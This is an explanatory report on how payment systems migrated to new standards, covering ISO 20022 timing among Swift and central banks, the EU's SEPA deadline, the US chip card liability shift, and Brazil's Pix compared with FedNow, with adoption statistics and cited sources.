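Swift and the European Central Bank each delayed their projects in response to the other. When Swift postponed its start by a year in March 2020, the European Central Bank extended its own project by a year. In October 2022, Swift followed the European Central Bank's four-month delay with a delay of its own.

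Canada's operator, Payments Canada, had its technology ready to install in November 2022 as planned, but left it inactive until March 2023. In February 2023, The Clearing House postponed the CHIPS change by five months, partly because of the earlier delays elsewhere. So a shortage of testing time in some euro-area countries delayed the change in Canada and contributed to the delay in the United States.

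The operators had good reasons to move together. Many of the same banks use several of these systems, and one payment may pass through two or three of them. If Fedwire still uses the old format, an American bank that receives a long new-format message over Swift may have to leave out some of the information when it forwards the payment over Fedwire.

The drawback is that the slowest system can delay the others. One commenter asked the Federal Reserve to work with other operators to leave enough time between their switch dates, so that a delay in one switch would not affect the next.

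As a partial workaround, the Reserve Banks planned a small change to the old Fedwire format for November 2022, so that an existing 9,000-character field could carry the full text of a longer ISO 20022 message. Text in that field was less useful than properly labelled data, but nothing had to be cut. This made it safer for Fedwire to switch well after Swift had begun. The Federal Reserve gave domestic reasons for its later delays.

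Like the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England decided against a phased switch. It had planned to start CHAPS on a restricted version of the new format in June 2022 and move to the full version in February 2023. In January 2022 it dropped the restricted stage and chose a single-day switch, initially scheduled for April 2023.

The operators of Fedwire and CHIPS had planned to switch at about the same time, as many banks wanted, but the rescheduled dates were 15 months apart. Two commenters had warned the Federal Reserve Board against a simultaneous switch because, if a fault stopped both systems, banks would have no other operator to process their wire transfers.

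## Europe's common credit transfers and direct debits, 2008 to 2014

The Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) replaced each euro country's separate system for paying wages, rent and electricity bills with a common one. Swift and the Federal Reserve mainly had to get banks to change their software, but SEPA also depended on the employers, town halls and sports clubs that send payment files to their banks. Banks began the change voluntarily in 2008 and EU law later made it compulsory, so SEPA is a good case for judging how much a legal deadline adds to a change already under way.

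SEPA covers two kinds of payment. In a credit transfer the payer sends the money, as an employer does on payday. In a direct debit the payee collects it, as an electricity company does each month, with the customer's permission, called a mandate. The European Payments Council, the banking industry's self-regulatory body, wrote common rules for both. Each account has an IBAN (international bank account number) instead of a national number. Banks exchange the payments as ISO 20022 messages, a standard SEPA used years before Swift and Fedwire moved to it.

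### The voluntary years

Banks launched Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) transfers on 28 January 2008 and SEPA direct debits in November 2009. The industry missed its own December 2010 deadline for general use by a wide margin. By August 2010, almost 4,500 banks with more than 95% of the EU's payment volume had joined the transfer scheme, according to the European Central Bank's *Single Euro Payments Area Seventh Progress Report* (2010), but only 9.3% of the euro area's transfers used it.

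| Date | Share of transfers using SEPA | Share of direct debits using SEPA |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 4.5% | Not yet launched |
| August 2010 | 9.3% | Well below 1% |
| December 2011 | About 21% (estimate) | |
| December 2012 | 34.9% | 1.9% |

The 2009 figure comes from the Finextra blog post *so far so bad*, and the 2012 figures come from the ECB's *SEPA Migration Report* (2013). The 2011 figure is an estimate from a smooth curve between the ECB's figures for 2010 and 2012. The share in 2008 must have been very small, because a July 2009 research note, listed in European Sources Online's *SEPA* (2009), still gave a share of just under 2%.

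The ECB counted only payments that passed through the clearing systems banks use to exchange them, so it left out transfers between two accounts at the same bank. The figures also overstate how many customers had switched to the new formats, because a company could send a file in the old format and pay somebody to convert it, and the payment would still count as a SEPA payment.

### Why banks and their customers waited

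The national formats still worked. EU rules required banks to be able to receive SEPA payments but not necessarily to send them, according to the *SEPA Survey 2012 Report* (2012), so a bank could comply and still leave its customers on the old system. A bank that promoted SEPA had to run both systems at once. The ECB listed these duplicate costs among the reasons for the slow start, along with the weak economy and the disadvantage of moving first in a network business. That disadvantage is an example of the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described.

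Customers had even less reason to move. An employer that paid all its staff within one country gained little from a European format, but it had to replace every account number in its payroll file and produce the file in XML.

Direct debits took more work. For example, to keep collecting the same monthly fees from the same 2,000 members, a gym needed 2,000 IBANs, an identifier for itself and a unique reference for each member's mandate. Many of the old national schemes had never used these references. In some countries the members' banks had always kept the mandates. Under SEPA the gym had to keep them, so it also had to get the details from those banks and set up a process for storing, changing and cancelling mandates.

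Banks and companies also held each other up. A company couldn't finish its project until it had tested its files with its bank, but many banks hadn't yet adapted the online services that customers would use to send those files. The ECB called this a "causality dilemma" and asked banks to move first, by June 2013. Small firms also had to wait for their software suppliers. The big suppliers' products were often too expensive for them, and many small suppliers had nothing that met the new rules.

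Some companies put off switching to SEPA direct debits until a faster option arrived. A first debit normally took five business days to collect, and later ones took two, but banks in Germany, Spain and Austria were planning a one-day option.

Many banks wanted a law setting a common end date for the old formats, because a bank that dropped them alone risked losing customers to rivals that still accepted them. Customers were less keen. In April 2010 the End-Users Committee accepted end dates in principle but opposed binding ones while important issues remained unresolved (*EUC comments on SEPA migration end-date discussion paper*).

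### The end date

The European Commission proposed a law in December 2010. National transfers would end 12 months after it took effect and national direct debits after 24 months, according to the European Commission's *Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA)* (2010). A year later the European Parliament and the member states settled on 1 February 2014 for both, as The Global Treasurer's *SEPA End Date Agreed* (2011) reported. The result, Regulation 260/2012, took effect on 31 March 2012 and left 22 months to prepare. (The EU later set legal deadlines for instant payments too.)

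The regulation applied to customers as well as banks. Any company bigger than a micro-enterprise had to submit its batches of payments in the new XML format, and after the deadline banks had to reject files that didn't comply. Member states could waive this requirement until February 2016. Seven of them, including Spain and Italy, let companies keep using their old file formats, which banks then converted.

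Elsewhere, companies could still buy file conversion, but only as a separately priced service carried out before the bank received the payment order. The European Commission had found in 2012 that some public bodies complied only because their banks converted their files.

In March 2013 the ECB asked everyone to finish migrating by September. It wanted countries where payees already kept the mandates to move more than half of their direct debits by then, and other countries at least a third. In September, only 6.84% of the euro area's direct debits had moved, according to the ECB's *Second SEPA Migration Report* (2013).

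The ECB worried that banks and software suppliers would not have enough staff if everyone switched in the last few weeks. Banks had not built their test systems to take files from huge numbers of customers at once, and companies that had already switched reported needing time afterwards to fix problems. The ECB still insisted that there was "no alternative" to meeting the deadline.

### Six more months

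On 9 January 2014, 23 days before the deadline, the Commission proposed letting banks process payments in the old formats until 1 August, with member states not penalising anyone for using them before then. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) stressed that the end date had not changed, but the European Parliament's *Migration to Union-wide credit transfers and direct debits* (2014) called the final law a postponement.

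The problem was mostly legal, because banks could still process the old types of payment but the law would have forced them to refuse these from 1 February. Small firms and local authorities were the least prepared, and they and their customers would have suffered most. The Commission kept the extension short to maintain the pressure to switch and to limit banks' cost of running two systems.

The ECB sounded much less worried. On the same day, the ECB's *Statement of the Eurosystem on SEPA Migration End Date* (2014) said the pace was "high and accelerating" and urged everyone to finish by 1 February. Its next monthly figures supported it:

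| Month | Transfers | Direct debits |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| October 2013 | 59.9% | 11.5% |
| November 2013 | 64.1% | 26% |
| December 2013 | 74% | 41% |
| February 2014 | 93.9% | 80.3% |

The December figures come from the ECB's *New statistics show SEPA migration gathers pace in December* (2014). The February figures are also the ECB's, as quoted in *ECB SEPA Statistics* (2014), a post on SEPA for Corporates, a website for company finance staff.

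The extension doesn't seem to have stopped the rush to switch, probably because most large users had already fixed their dates. But in February about 6% of transfers and 20% of direct debits still used the old formats, and without the extension banks would have had to refuse most of them, apart from those covered by national waivers. Swift's paid conversion service similarly allowed payments in old formats to continue in 2025.

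Changing a law takes longer than changing an operator's timetable. Parliament and the Council of member states adopted the extension on 26 February and published it on 20 March, backdated to 31 January, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) No 248/2014* (2014). Banks therefore processed old-style payments for several weeks before the law allowing this existed. The Commission later judged that six months had been enough for a smooth transition, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

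Common credit transfers took about six years from first live use to pass 90% adoption, which was just under two years after the law took effect. The final date for both credit transfers and direct debits was six months after the original legal deadline, and three years and seven months after the industry's own.

### Differences between countries

Euro area countries switched at very different speeds. Luxembourg and Cyprus had moved more than half of their transfers by the first half of 2010, before the Commission had proposed a law. By the end of 2012, Slovenia and Finland had moved practically all of theirs, while four countries were still below 10%. Only Slovenia had finished moving its direct debits by then.

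SEPA for Corporates sorted the countries by their share in the two months around the deadline. The table shows the number of countries in each band:

| Share using SEPA | Transfers, January 2014 | Transfers, February 2014 | Direct debits, January 2014 | Direct debits, February 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 7 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 80–90% | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 60–80% | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Below 60% | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

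(One country had no figure for February. The direct debit columns leave out Finland and Estonia, which were replacing direct debits with transfers, and Latvia, which had just joined the euro.)

Six countries were still below 60% for direct debits, but the euro area as a whole had reached 80.3%, so the big markets must have moved very fast. Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands accounted for more than 85% of the euro area's direct debits, and their use of SEPA was still marginal in September. Even if every other country had finished migrating by February, these four would have needed an average of about 77% to bring the total to 80.3%.

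### Did the law move the market?

Voluntary adoption of SEPA transfers was speeding up by 2010, which casts some doubt on the usual account that it failed and legislation was needed. Their share of credit transfers roughly doubled between August 2009 and August 2010. The European Commission (2010) estimated that at the pace seen so far the change would take more than 30 years, but it appears to have assumed straight-line growth, since 7.5% in the 27 months to April 2010 works out at 100% in 360 months.

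The logistic curve used earlier for Swift gives a fairer estimate of what might have happened without a law. Between those two dates, the odds that a transfer used SEPA grew by a factor of 2.18. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, SEPA's share of transfers would have been 39% in December 2012, 48% in June 2013 and 61% in February 2014. It would have passed 90% in about May 2016.

The actual figures were 34.9%, 40% and 93.9%. The law had no visible effect on transfers in its first 15 months, when they ran slightly behind the old trend. Some companies may even have slowed down once they knew the deadline, since they now had no reason to switch early. The share then rose by 16 percentage points between June and September 2013, which the ECB attributed largely to governments. Central administrations in France, Ireland and Italy had just finished moving their own payments. The share surged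 again in the final weeks before the deadline.

By this estimate, the law brought near-complete use of the common transfers forward by a little over two years. The estimate is rough because it rests on two data points, one of them from a blog, though the official figures for April and August 2010 give a similar result, with 90% use reached at the end of 2016. Some of the early growth may not have been voluntary, because EU finance ministers were already backing an end date in December 2009 and some users may have switched in anticipation. It is also doubtful that all the smallest firms would have switched while their old formats still worked. Both considerations suggest that the law did more than the estimate implies.

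Direct debits had hardly begun to move to the common scheme before the law forced the change. Three years after the scheme's launch, its share of direct debits was 1.9%, and about 14 months later it was 80.3%. No plausible curve through the early figures comes close to that. The scheme had its own problems, such as the mandates, but companies solved most of them within months once they had to.

Direct debits also show that a deadline can work without a long period of growing use beforehand. Since November 2010, EU law had already required euro area banks that handled direct debits to accept SEPA ones, so a gym that switched could still collect from all its members, whichever banks they used. This removed the disadvantage of switching early, but the old national schemes reached the same members, and most companies stayed with them until the law was about to close them.

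## Chip cards in the United States, 2011 to 2025

The card networks (Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover) pushed American banks and shops to adopt chip cards by changing their rules on who pays for fraud. From 1 October 2015, a shop that could not read chips might have to cover the losses from a counterfeit card. A rule like this, which moves fraud losses to the party that has not adopted the new technology, is called a liability shift. No law required banks or shops to adopt chip cards, and the old cards kept working.

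By the tenth anniversary of the shift, chips handled 93.51% of in-person card payments in the United States, according to Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10*. Chips took about 12 years from Visa's first announcement to reach near-complete use, and counterfeit fraud fell less than the industry hoped.

### How a chip defeats a copied card

A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase. Hughes (2016) explains in *The U.S. EMV Chip Card Migration* that a thief who steals this data can copy it onto another card's stripe and buy things with that card.

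The chip in a payment card is a tiny computer. For each purchase, it uses secret data stored inside it to calculate a new code, which shows that the card is genuine. A thief who records everything that passes between the card and the terminal can't use the recorded code for another purchase, and only the real chip can produce a new one.

American chip cards kept their magnetic stripes so that they would work in shops without chip readers, but this meant a thief could still copy the stripe. Figliola (2016), in *The EMV Chip Card Transition*, describes how British banks added a flag to the stripe showing that the card has a chip. A thief who copies the stripe also copies the flag, so a chip-reading terminal can detect the fake. A terminal that reads only stripes still accepts it.

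Chip cards and chip terminals are of little use without each other. If half the cards and half the terminals in a country had chips, spread at random, only a quarter of purchases would use a chip. This makes chip cards a network-level change, like a new message standard.

Chips don't prevent fraud in online purchases, where the buyer types in the card number. They also don't stop a thief from using a stolen card in a shop, unless the card requires a PIN.

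### Who pays for a counterfeit card

Suppose a thief copies the stripe of somebody's card and uses the copy to buy a $500 television. The customer reports the purchase and gets the money back. Before October 2015, the bank that issued the real card usually bore the $500. The table shows who has borne it since:

| The real card | The shop's terminal | What happens to the copy | Who loses the $500 |
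|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | It works | The bank |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | It works, because the real card has no chip either | The bank |
| Has a chip | Stripe only | It works, because the terminal reads the stripe | The shop |
| Has a chip | Reads chips | It usually fails | The bank, if the payment goes through |

The shift changed the outcome only where the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could not read the chip. In that case the bank makes a chargeback, in which the company that processes the shop's card payments takes the $500 from the shop's account and returns it to the bank.

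The liability shift gave banks a reason to move first, because a bank that issued chip cards could pass on its losses at every shop with an old terminal. Each new chip card then raised the risk for those shops and gave them more reason to upgrade. The shops that delayed bore the cost of their own delay, whereas in the earlier example of ten banks changing their message format, the early movers bore the cost of everyone else's.

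Mastercard, American Express and Discover applied a similar rule to lost and stolen cards, treating a PIN as safer than a signature, but Visa did not. The networks needed no legislation to do this, and they could assign losses the same way when an AI agent pays for a customer.

### Four years' notice and a slow start

Europay, Mastercard and Visa developed the EMV chip standard in the 1990s. Visa announced its plan to bring the standard to the United States in August 2011, and the other three networks followed in 2012. Everyone therefore had more than three years to prepare, but could not use all of that time.

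Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, describe a long dispute over debit cards. A federal rule requires every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks. Visa and Mastercard owned the rights to the chip technology and could have shut out the smaller American debit networks by refusing to share it. They began signing agreements with those networks only in February 2014, 20 months before the liability shift. Meanwhile, retailers fought the Federal Reserve in court over debit card fees until January 2015. Figliola estimates that card issuers lost more than three years of planning time because of the debit problems.

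Four months after the shift, only 37% of merchant locations were ready for chip cards, according to a survey by the consultancy Strawhecker Group reported in Security Magazine's *EMV Merchant Adoption Slower Than Expected* (2016). The largest retailers were installing terminals, but many smaller ones told surveyors that they didn't need them, couldn't afford them or weren't worried about fraud. At the House Committee on Small Business hearing *The EMV Deadline and What It Means for Small Businesses* (2015), chairman Steve Chabot cited a survey in which 23% of small employers that took electronic payments knew nothing about chip cards.

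Cost was an obstacle. Figliola reports estimates of $100 to $600 per terminal, and about $100 million for the retailer Target to convert its 1,800 stores, or roughly $55,000 a store. Analysts expected the national conversion to cost $6 billion to $8 billion, with merchants paying three quarters. Digital Transactions later gave an estimate of $10.5 billion for banks, merchants and cash machine operators together.

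After a merchant bought chip readers, each installation still needed certification before it could process chip payments. Digital Transactions reports that certification might take three or four weeks for a simple terminal but four to six months for a till system that combined software, hardware and payment processing from three different companies. Medium-sized merchants suffered most. Merchants waiting for certification still had to cover losses from counterfeit cards.

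In 2016 Visa softened the rule by barring banks from charging back counterfeit purchases under $25 and limiting them to ten fraud chargebacks per account. Both limits lasted until April 2018.

| Period | Share of in-person card payments made by chip |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.98% |
| Year to June 2016 | 7.2% |
| 2016 | 18.61% |
| Year to June 2017 | 31.4% |
| 2022 | Nearly 90% (credit and ordinary debit cards) |
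| 2024 | 93.51% |

Most of these figures come from EMVCo, the body that runs the standard, as reported in Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*, ATM Marketplace's *EMV transactions near 60 percent globally, lifted by US adoption* (2017) and Digital Transactions. The 2022 figure is from Federal Reserve data. EMVCo's figures lag slightly because they are averages over 12 months.

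Between the year to June 2016 and the year to June 2017, the odds that a payment used a chip grew by a factor of 5.9. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, as in the logistic curve used earlier for Swift and SEPA, chips would have passed 90% of payments in the year to about March 2019. The actual share was still just short of 90% in 2022. Unlike Swift's messages, American chip payments fell behind their curve once the most willing shops had switched.

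Merchants were slower than banks to finish the switch to chip cards. In June 2019, King (2019), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, described the industry as close to full adoption. By then, cards with chips accounted for 97% of payment value, but only about two thirds of merchant locations could accept them, according to Riley (2019), in *Credit Card Life After Chip and PIN Implementation*. Strawhecker Group had expected 90% of locations to be ready in 2017. The pandemic probably sped up adoption among the remaining merchants, because customers wanted to pay without touching anything and many chip terminals could also take contactless payments.

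### What the shift cost shops

The Kansas City Fed study by Hayashi and colleagues used chargeback records to measure who was paying. Several companies that process card payments for merchants supplied their totals for October 2013 to September 2014 and October 2015 to September 2016. The first sample covered a little over 20% of the country's Visa and Mastercard payments and the second about 30%, excluding debit payments made with a PIN.

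Merchants' losses from in-person fraud rose from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points between the two periods, where one basis point is $1 in every $10,000 of sales. In the second period, merchants lost 9.24 basis points on magnetic-stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments. Fraud on stripe payments had not risen overall, so the study attributes most of the increase to the shift of losses from banks to merchants.

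The gap between merchants' losses of 9.24 and 0.02 greatly overstates how much fraud chips prevent, because banks bear nearly all the fraud on chip payments. In 2016, total fraud on credit cards was about a quarter lower for chip payments (12.2 basis points) than for stripe payments (16.0). On debit cards it was just over 50% lower (2.71 compared with 5.86).

The study is more useful for explaining why some shops moved sooner than others:

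| Type of merchant | Merchants' fraud losses on stripe payments, in basis points | Chip share of in-person sales |
|---|---|---|
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | 25.43 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | 12.56 | 46% |
| Travel | 8.96 | 18% |
| Restaurants and bars | 2.99 | 13% |

At these rates, a clothing store that receives $500,000 a year in magnetic-stripe payments would lose about $1,270 a year to fraud, so $600 of new terminals would pay for themselves in under six months. A restaurant with the same amount of stripe payments would lose about $150 a year, so the terminals would take four years to pay for themselves. These are averages, but a restaurant owner who waited in 2016 probably made a sensible decision, especially if switching required a new till system, which costs far more than a terminal.

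### Fuel pumps

The networks gave fuel pumps two extra years, until October 2017, because converting them was complicated and expensive. The Green Sheet explains that states certify pumps to make sure they measure and charge for fuel correctly, so a station that adds a chip reader may have to get the whole pump certified again.

In December 2016, Visa and Mastercard postponed the liability shift for gas pumps from October 2017 to October 2020, as ABA Banking Journal's *Visa, MasterCard Delay Gas Pump EMV Liability Shift to 2020* (2016) reported. Suitable equipment was not ready, according to Visa's *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed*. In the meantime, Visa flagged any station whose pumps took at least $10,000 in counterfeit payments in a month, if these made up at least 0.2% of sales. The station then had about four months to improve before banks could charge the losses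 back.

The pandemic then disrupted work on the pumps, and after requests from the convenience store association NACS, the networks moved the deadline again, to April 2021. *Card Firms Postpone EMV Deadline* (Blom, 2020) describes this as a six-month reprieve. Many stations were still going to miss the final deadline, according to American Banker's *EMV deadline nears for gas stations, but many won't make it*. In total, the networks delayed the deadline for pumps by three and a half years but never delayed the one for shops.

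Thieves may have targeted fuel pumps because of the exemption. Hayashi and colleagues found that in-person fraud losses at fuel stations rose from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points after October 2015, and inferred that fraud had increased there. But their category includes payments inside the stations' shops, which did not get the extra time given to pumps, so some of the rise may come from the liability shift rather than from more fraud.

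### Britain's earlier change

The United Kingdom began moving to chip cards in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006, according to Hayashi and colleagues. The United States started nine years later, counting from Visa's announcement, and took about three times as long.

The delay made the country a target for card fraud. Criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in places that did not check for a chip, including the United States. The Atlanta Fed (2020) reported that the American rate of in-person card fraud was more than three times the British, French and Australian rates in 2012, 2015 and 2016.

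Hayashi and colleagues partly attribute the different course of the American change to the lack of any government initiative or mandate. But Britain and the United States also differed in other ways. British cards used a PIN, while American shops had to handle cards that required a PIN, a signature or neither. The American debit dispute held back debit cards, and converting credit and debit cards separately was risky. Canada had converted credit cards first, and thieves turned to debit cards. The British case therefore can't show how much faster the American change would have been with a government mandate.

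### Where the fraud went

According to the figures Chabot gave at the hearing, counterfeit fraud in British shops fell by 56% after the change, while online fraud rose by 64%. The United States seemed to be following the same pattern. In Federal Reserve (2018) data, in-person card fraud fell notably from 2015 to 2016, but remote fraud, which is mostly online, rose so much that the total rate barely changed. The remote fraud rate rose from 15.5 to 18.7 basis points on credit cards and from 14.7 to 17.8 on debit cards.

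Card fraud has shifted from counterfeiting toward remote fraud since then. Counterfeiting made up 44% of American card fraud in 2015 and remote fraud 39%, according to Digital Transactions' *Remote Fraud Set To Dethrone Counterfeiting*. In 2023, counterfeiting made up 17.5% of debit card fraud and remote fraud 54.3%, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. The comparison is approximate because the 2015 figures include credit cards.

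Chip cards were one cause of the rise in online fraud, but much of the fraud moved online because shopping did. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no jump in the online fraud rate for debit cards after the switch to chip cards. On the large networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before most shops had chip readers, and then by less than 2 basis points more by 2017. Online debit purchases on those networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021.

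Hayashi suggests that American thieves also had less reason to move, because the stripe still worked. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, gives these debit card fraud rates, in basis points:

| Type of fraud | Type of network | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Large networks that traditionally used signatures | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit | Networks that traditionally used PINs | 3.2 | 1.7 |
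| Lost or stolen card | Large networks that traditionally used signatures | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen card | Networks that traditionally used PINs | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The figures cover only debit cards from larger banks, and Hayashi had to estimate how those banks' sales divided between shops and websites. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that chips nearly eliminated counterfeiting. In Australia and France, the counterfeit rate was about 0.1 in 2021.

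One explanation is that thieves hide devices in card readers, copy the magnetic stripes and make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. A terminal that cannot read the chip may use the stripe instead. The bank usually bears the loss when this happens, so the liability shift gives the shop no reason to refuse the card. The large networks also stopped requiring signatures in 2018 without requiring PINs, which made stolen cards easier to use.

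### A price compared with a legal deadline

The card networks' rule made delay expensive, while the EU's law on common payments set a deadline for switching. Credit transfers in the common EU format rose from about a third of the euro area's total to more than 90% in 14 months. Chip payments in the United States took about six years to go from a similar share, 31.4%, to more than 90%.

The October 2015 shift in fraud liability got American merchants to start adopting chip cards. The technology had been available for well over a decade, but almost no American payments used it until the deadline was close. Visa's Stephanie Ericksen told a congressional hearing that 314,000 merchant locations accepted chips in mid-September 2015, up 470% in a year.

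A rule that makes shops liable for fraud is also much easier to introduce on time than one that requires them to adopt new technology. Most American shops were not ready in October 2015, but they could keep taking cards and risk the fraud losses. The EU had a requirement instead, and had to extend its deadline to avoid disrupting payments. The American rule also let businesses with little fraud wait until they needed new equipment anyway, so many restaurants avoided an early upgrade that would have saved them almost nothing.

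Under the 2015 rules, a shop with an old terminal pays only for the fraud at its own counter. But as long as some shops need the magnetic stripe, banks have to keep putting it on every card, and thieves can keep copying it. A restaurant that loses $150 a year to fraud because of its old terminal has no reason to consider what the stripe costs everybody else. Visa and the other card networks could have made these shops pay more, but removing the stripe requires an end date, which the 2015 rules did not set.

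## Instant payments in Brazil and the United States

Brazil's central bank dealt with reluctant banks more bluntly than the American card networks had. It ordered the largest ones to join its instant payment service, Pix, which went live in November 2020. The Federal Reserve opened a similar service, FedNow, in July 2023 and let each bank decide whether to use it. Both services move money between accounts at different banks within seconds, at any hour, and the payee can spend it immediately.

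Brazilians made about 80 billion Pix payments in 2025, or roughly 376 each. FedNow handled 8.4 million, about one for every 40 Americans. One likely reason is that Brazil required large banks to offer Pix, while US banks can choose whether to join FedNow. The two countries also differed in how customers paid, what it cost them and which payment methods they already used.

### From decision to launch

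Brazil's central bank first called for instant payments in a 2014 report, and in 2016 it held a workshop to encourage the industry to build them. Some firms introduced payments by QR code, but payer and payee had to be customers of the same firm. By 2018, according to its *Pix Management Report* (2023), the central bank had decided that the industry would not agree on an open system by itself. On 21 December that year it announced that it would write the rules and run the system. It started building the technology in October 2019 and launched the system 13 months later.

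The Federal Reserve had also begun by encouraging the industry. It started a joint programme in 2013, and in 2017 an industry task force asked it for a settlement service that never closes (Federal Reserve, 2019). The task force wanted everyone in the country to be able to receive fast payments by 2020, according to The Paypers' *The US Federal Reserve to launch real-time payment service by 2024* (2019). The Federal Reserve did not announce FedNow until August 2019, and it expected the service to open in 2023 or 2024, the Kansas City Fed reported.

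| | Pix | FedNow |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank starts pressing for faster payments | 2014 | 2013 |
| Decision to build | 21 December 2018 | 5 August 2019 |
| First live use | 16 November 2020 | 20 July 2023 |
| Time from decision to first live use | 23 months | 47 months |

FedNow took twice as long to launch as Brazil's Pix, but it launched on schedule. Part of the difference is that Brazil had done more of the design work before its decision, with a working group of more than 130 participants. The Federal Reserve proposed FedNow's features when it announced the service and settled them a year later. The launch still took almost three more years.

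### Institutions and payments

FedNow's membership has grown steadily:

| Date | Institutions on FedNow |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | 35 |
| October 2023 | 108 |
| August 2024 | Nearly 1,000 |
| End of 2024 | More than 1,100 |
| End of 2025 | More than 1,600 |
| July 2026 | More than 1,800 |

The first figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *The FedNow® Service for instant payments is live* (2023), and the second comes from its *FedNow® Service Hits New Milestone With More Than 100 Participating Organizations*. The August 2024 figure comes from ABA Banking Journal's *FedNow grew to $17.5B in transactions in third quarter 2024* (2024), and the two year-end figures come from Digital Transactions' *FedNow Tallies More Than 1,600 FIs in its Real-Time Payments Service* (2026). The latest figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *Soaring volume, participation mark three years of the FedNow® Service*.

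Pix had just over 900 active participants in December 2025, according to a presentation by two central bank officials, Duarte and Almeida (2025), in *Brazilian Fast Payment System*. FedNow has therefore connected about twice as many institutions as Pix, yet it carries a tiny fraction of the payments:

| Year | Pix payments | Per Brazilian | FedNow payments | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41.7 billion | 196 | 47,262 (from July) | 0.0001 |
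| 2024 | 63.5 billion | 298 | 1.5 million | 0.004 |
| 2025 | 80 billion | 376 | 8.4 million | 0.025 |

The Pix totals for 2023 and 2024 are sums of Duarte and Almeida's quarterly figures, and the 2025 total is from the president of Brazil's central bank, Galipolo (2026). The American totals are from the Federal Reserve's *FedNow® Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). The per-person figures assume populations of 213 million in Brazil and 340 million in the United States.

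FedNow is growing quickly from a low base. It settled 5.0 million payments in the second quarter of 2026, 83% more than in the first, according to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow* (2026). RTP, a private rival that The Clearing House launched in November 2017, carried 142 million in the same quarter, Payments Dive (2026) reported. At that rate, the two networks together would carry about 1.7 payments per American a year.

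The Federal Reserve has predicted that 7,000 to 8,000 of the country's roughly 9,000 institutions will join FedNow. About 500 joined in 2025, and at that pace membership would reach 7,000 in late 2036. If membership instead followed the logistic curve used earlier for Swift, it would reach 7,000 in 2032.

### Compulsory and optional participation

Any licensed payment provider in Brazil with more than 500,000 active customer accounts has to offer Pix. Only 35 institutions are that large, so the other 865 or more participants joined by choice. The rule removed the usual reason for small banks to wait until others joined, since they could immediately exchange payments with customers of every large bank.

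The Federal Reserve could not simply copy this rule. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, written before FedNow's launch, explains that the Board lacks "plenary regulatory or supervisory authority" over American payments. The Federal Reserve mostly influences them by offering services that banks may choose to use.

FedNow also lets banks join only to receive payments, and Payments Dive reports that many have done so. Sending is riskier because nobody can reverse the payment. The Federal Reserve does not publish how many FedNow members can send. On RTP, 156 of about 1,280 members can, or 12%. FedNow reaches about half of American savings and checking accounts, but customers whose banks only receive cannot start a FedNow payment.

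### Price, address and operator

Pix is free for individuals unless they use a personal account for business. The central bank charges directly connected institutions one centavo, a hundredth of a real, for every ten payments. Shops pay an average of about 0.22% of a sale for Pix, compared with 1.1% for debit cards and 2.2% for credit cards, according to *Fast payments design and adoption* (Frost, Koo Wilkens, Kosse and colleagues, 2024). On a 100-real sale, that is about 22 centavos instead of 1.10 or 2.20 reais, so shops have good reason to ask for Pix. Payments from people to businesses rose from 6% of Pix payments in December 2020 to 42% in June 2025.

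Paying with Pix is also easy. Before Pix, a Brazilian sending an ordinary bank transfer had to type in a lot of information about the payee's account. A Pix user can type the payee's phone number, e-mail address or tax number, or scan a QR code. The central bank keeps the directory that matches these identifiers to accounts and sets minimum standards for how Pix works in each bank's app. By 2025 people and firms had registered 920 million identifiers.

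Americans don't see FedNow itself, because banks build it into their own services. *FedNow and the Development of U.S. Fast Payments* (Wang and Phan, 2026) notes that each bank decides whether its customers can use it to pay a friend or a bill. As a result, FedNow's typical uses are very different from those of Brazil's Pix. The average Pix payment from a person to a business is $22, while the average FedNow payment in the second quarter of 2026 was about $55,000. FedNow's uses include house purchases, car loans and insurance payouts.

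Brazil's central bank writes the rules for instant payments and runs the settlement system and the directory, so it can change all of them together. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's network, FedNow, competes with RTP, which is owned by large banks that many small banks distrust. In early 2026, 837 institutions belonged to both networks, 888 only to FedNow and 356 only to RTP. The Federal Reserve launched FedNow without a link for exchanging messages with RTP, so a bank on only one network could not send an instant payment to a bank on only the other.

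The drawback of Brazil's arrangement is that the central bank regulates firms whose products compete with its own. For this reason, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Central Banks and Real-Time Payments* compares the central bank's rules with international standards of good governance. According to *PIX*, a study of how the central bank came to build its instant payment service, Brazil's big banks did not oppose the service because it did not hurt their interests enough.

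### What people were already using

In 2019 Brazilians made 77% of their transactions in cash. One type of bank transfer arrived the next business day, and the faster, same-day type did not work at weekends. Pix quickly replaced these transfers. Same-day transfers grew by 23% a year in the three years before Pix and shrank by 16% a year in the three years from 2021. Credit card payments kept growing, slightly faster than before, so Pix did not replace every older method.

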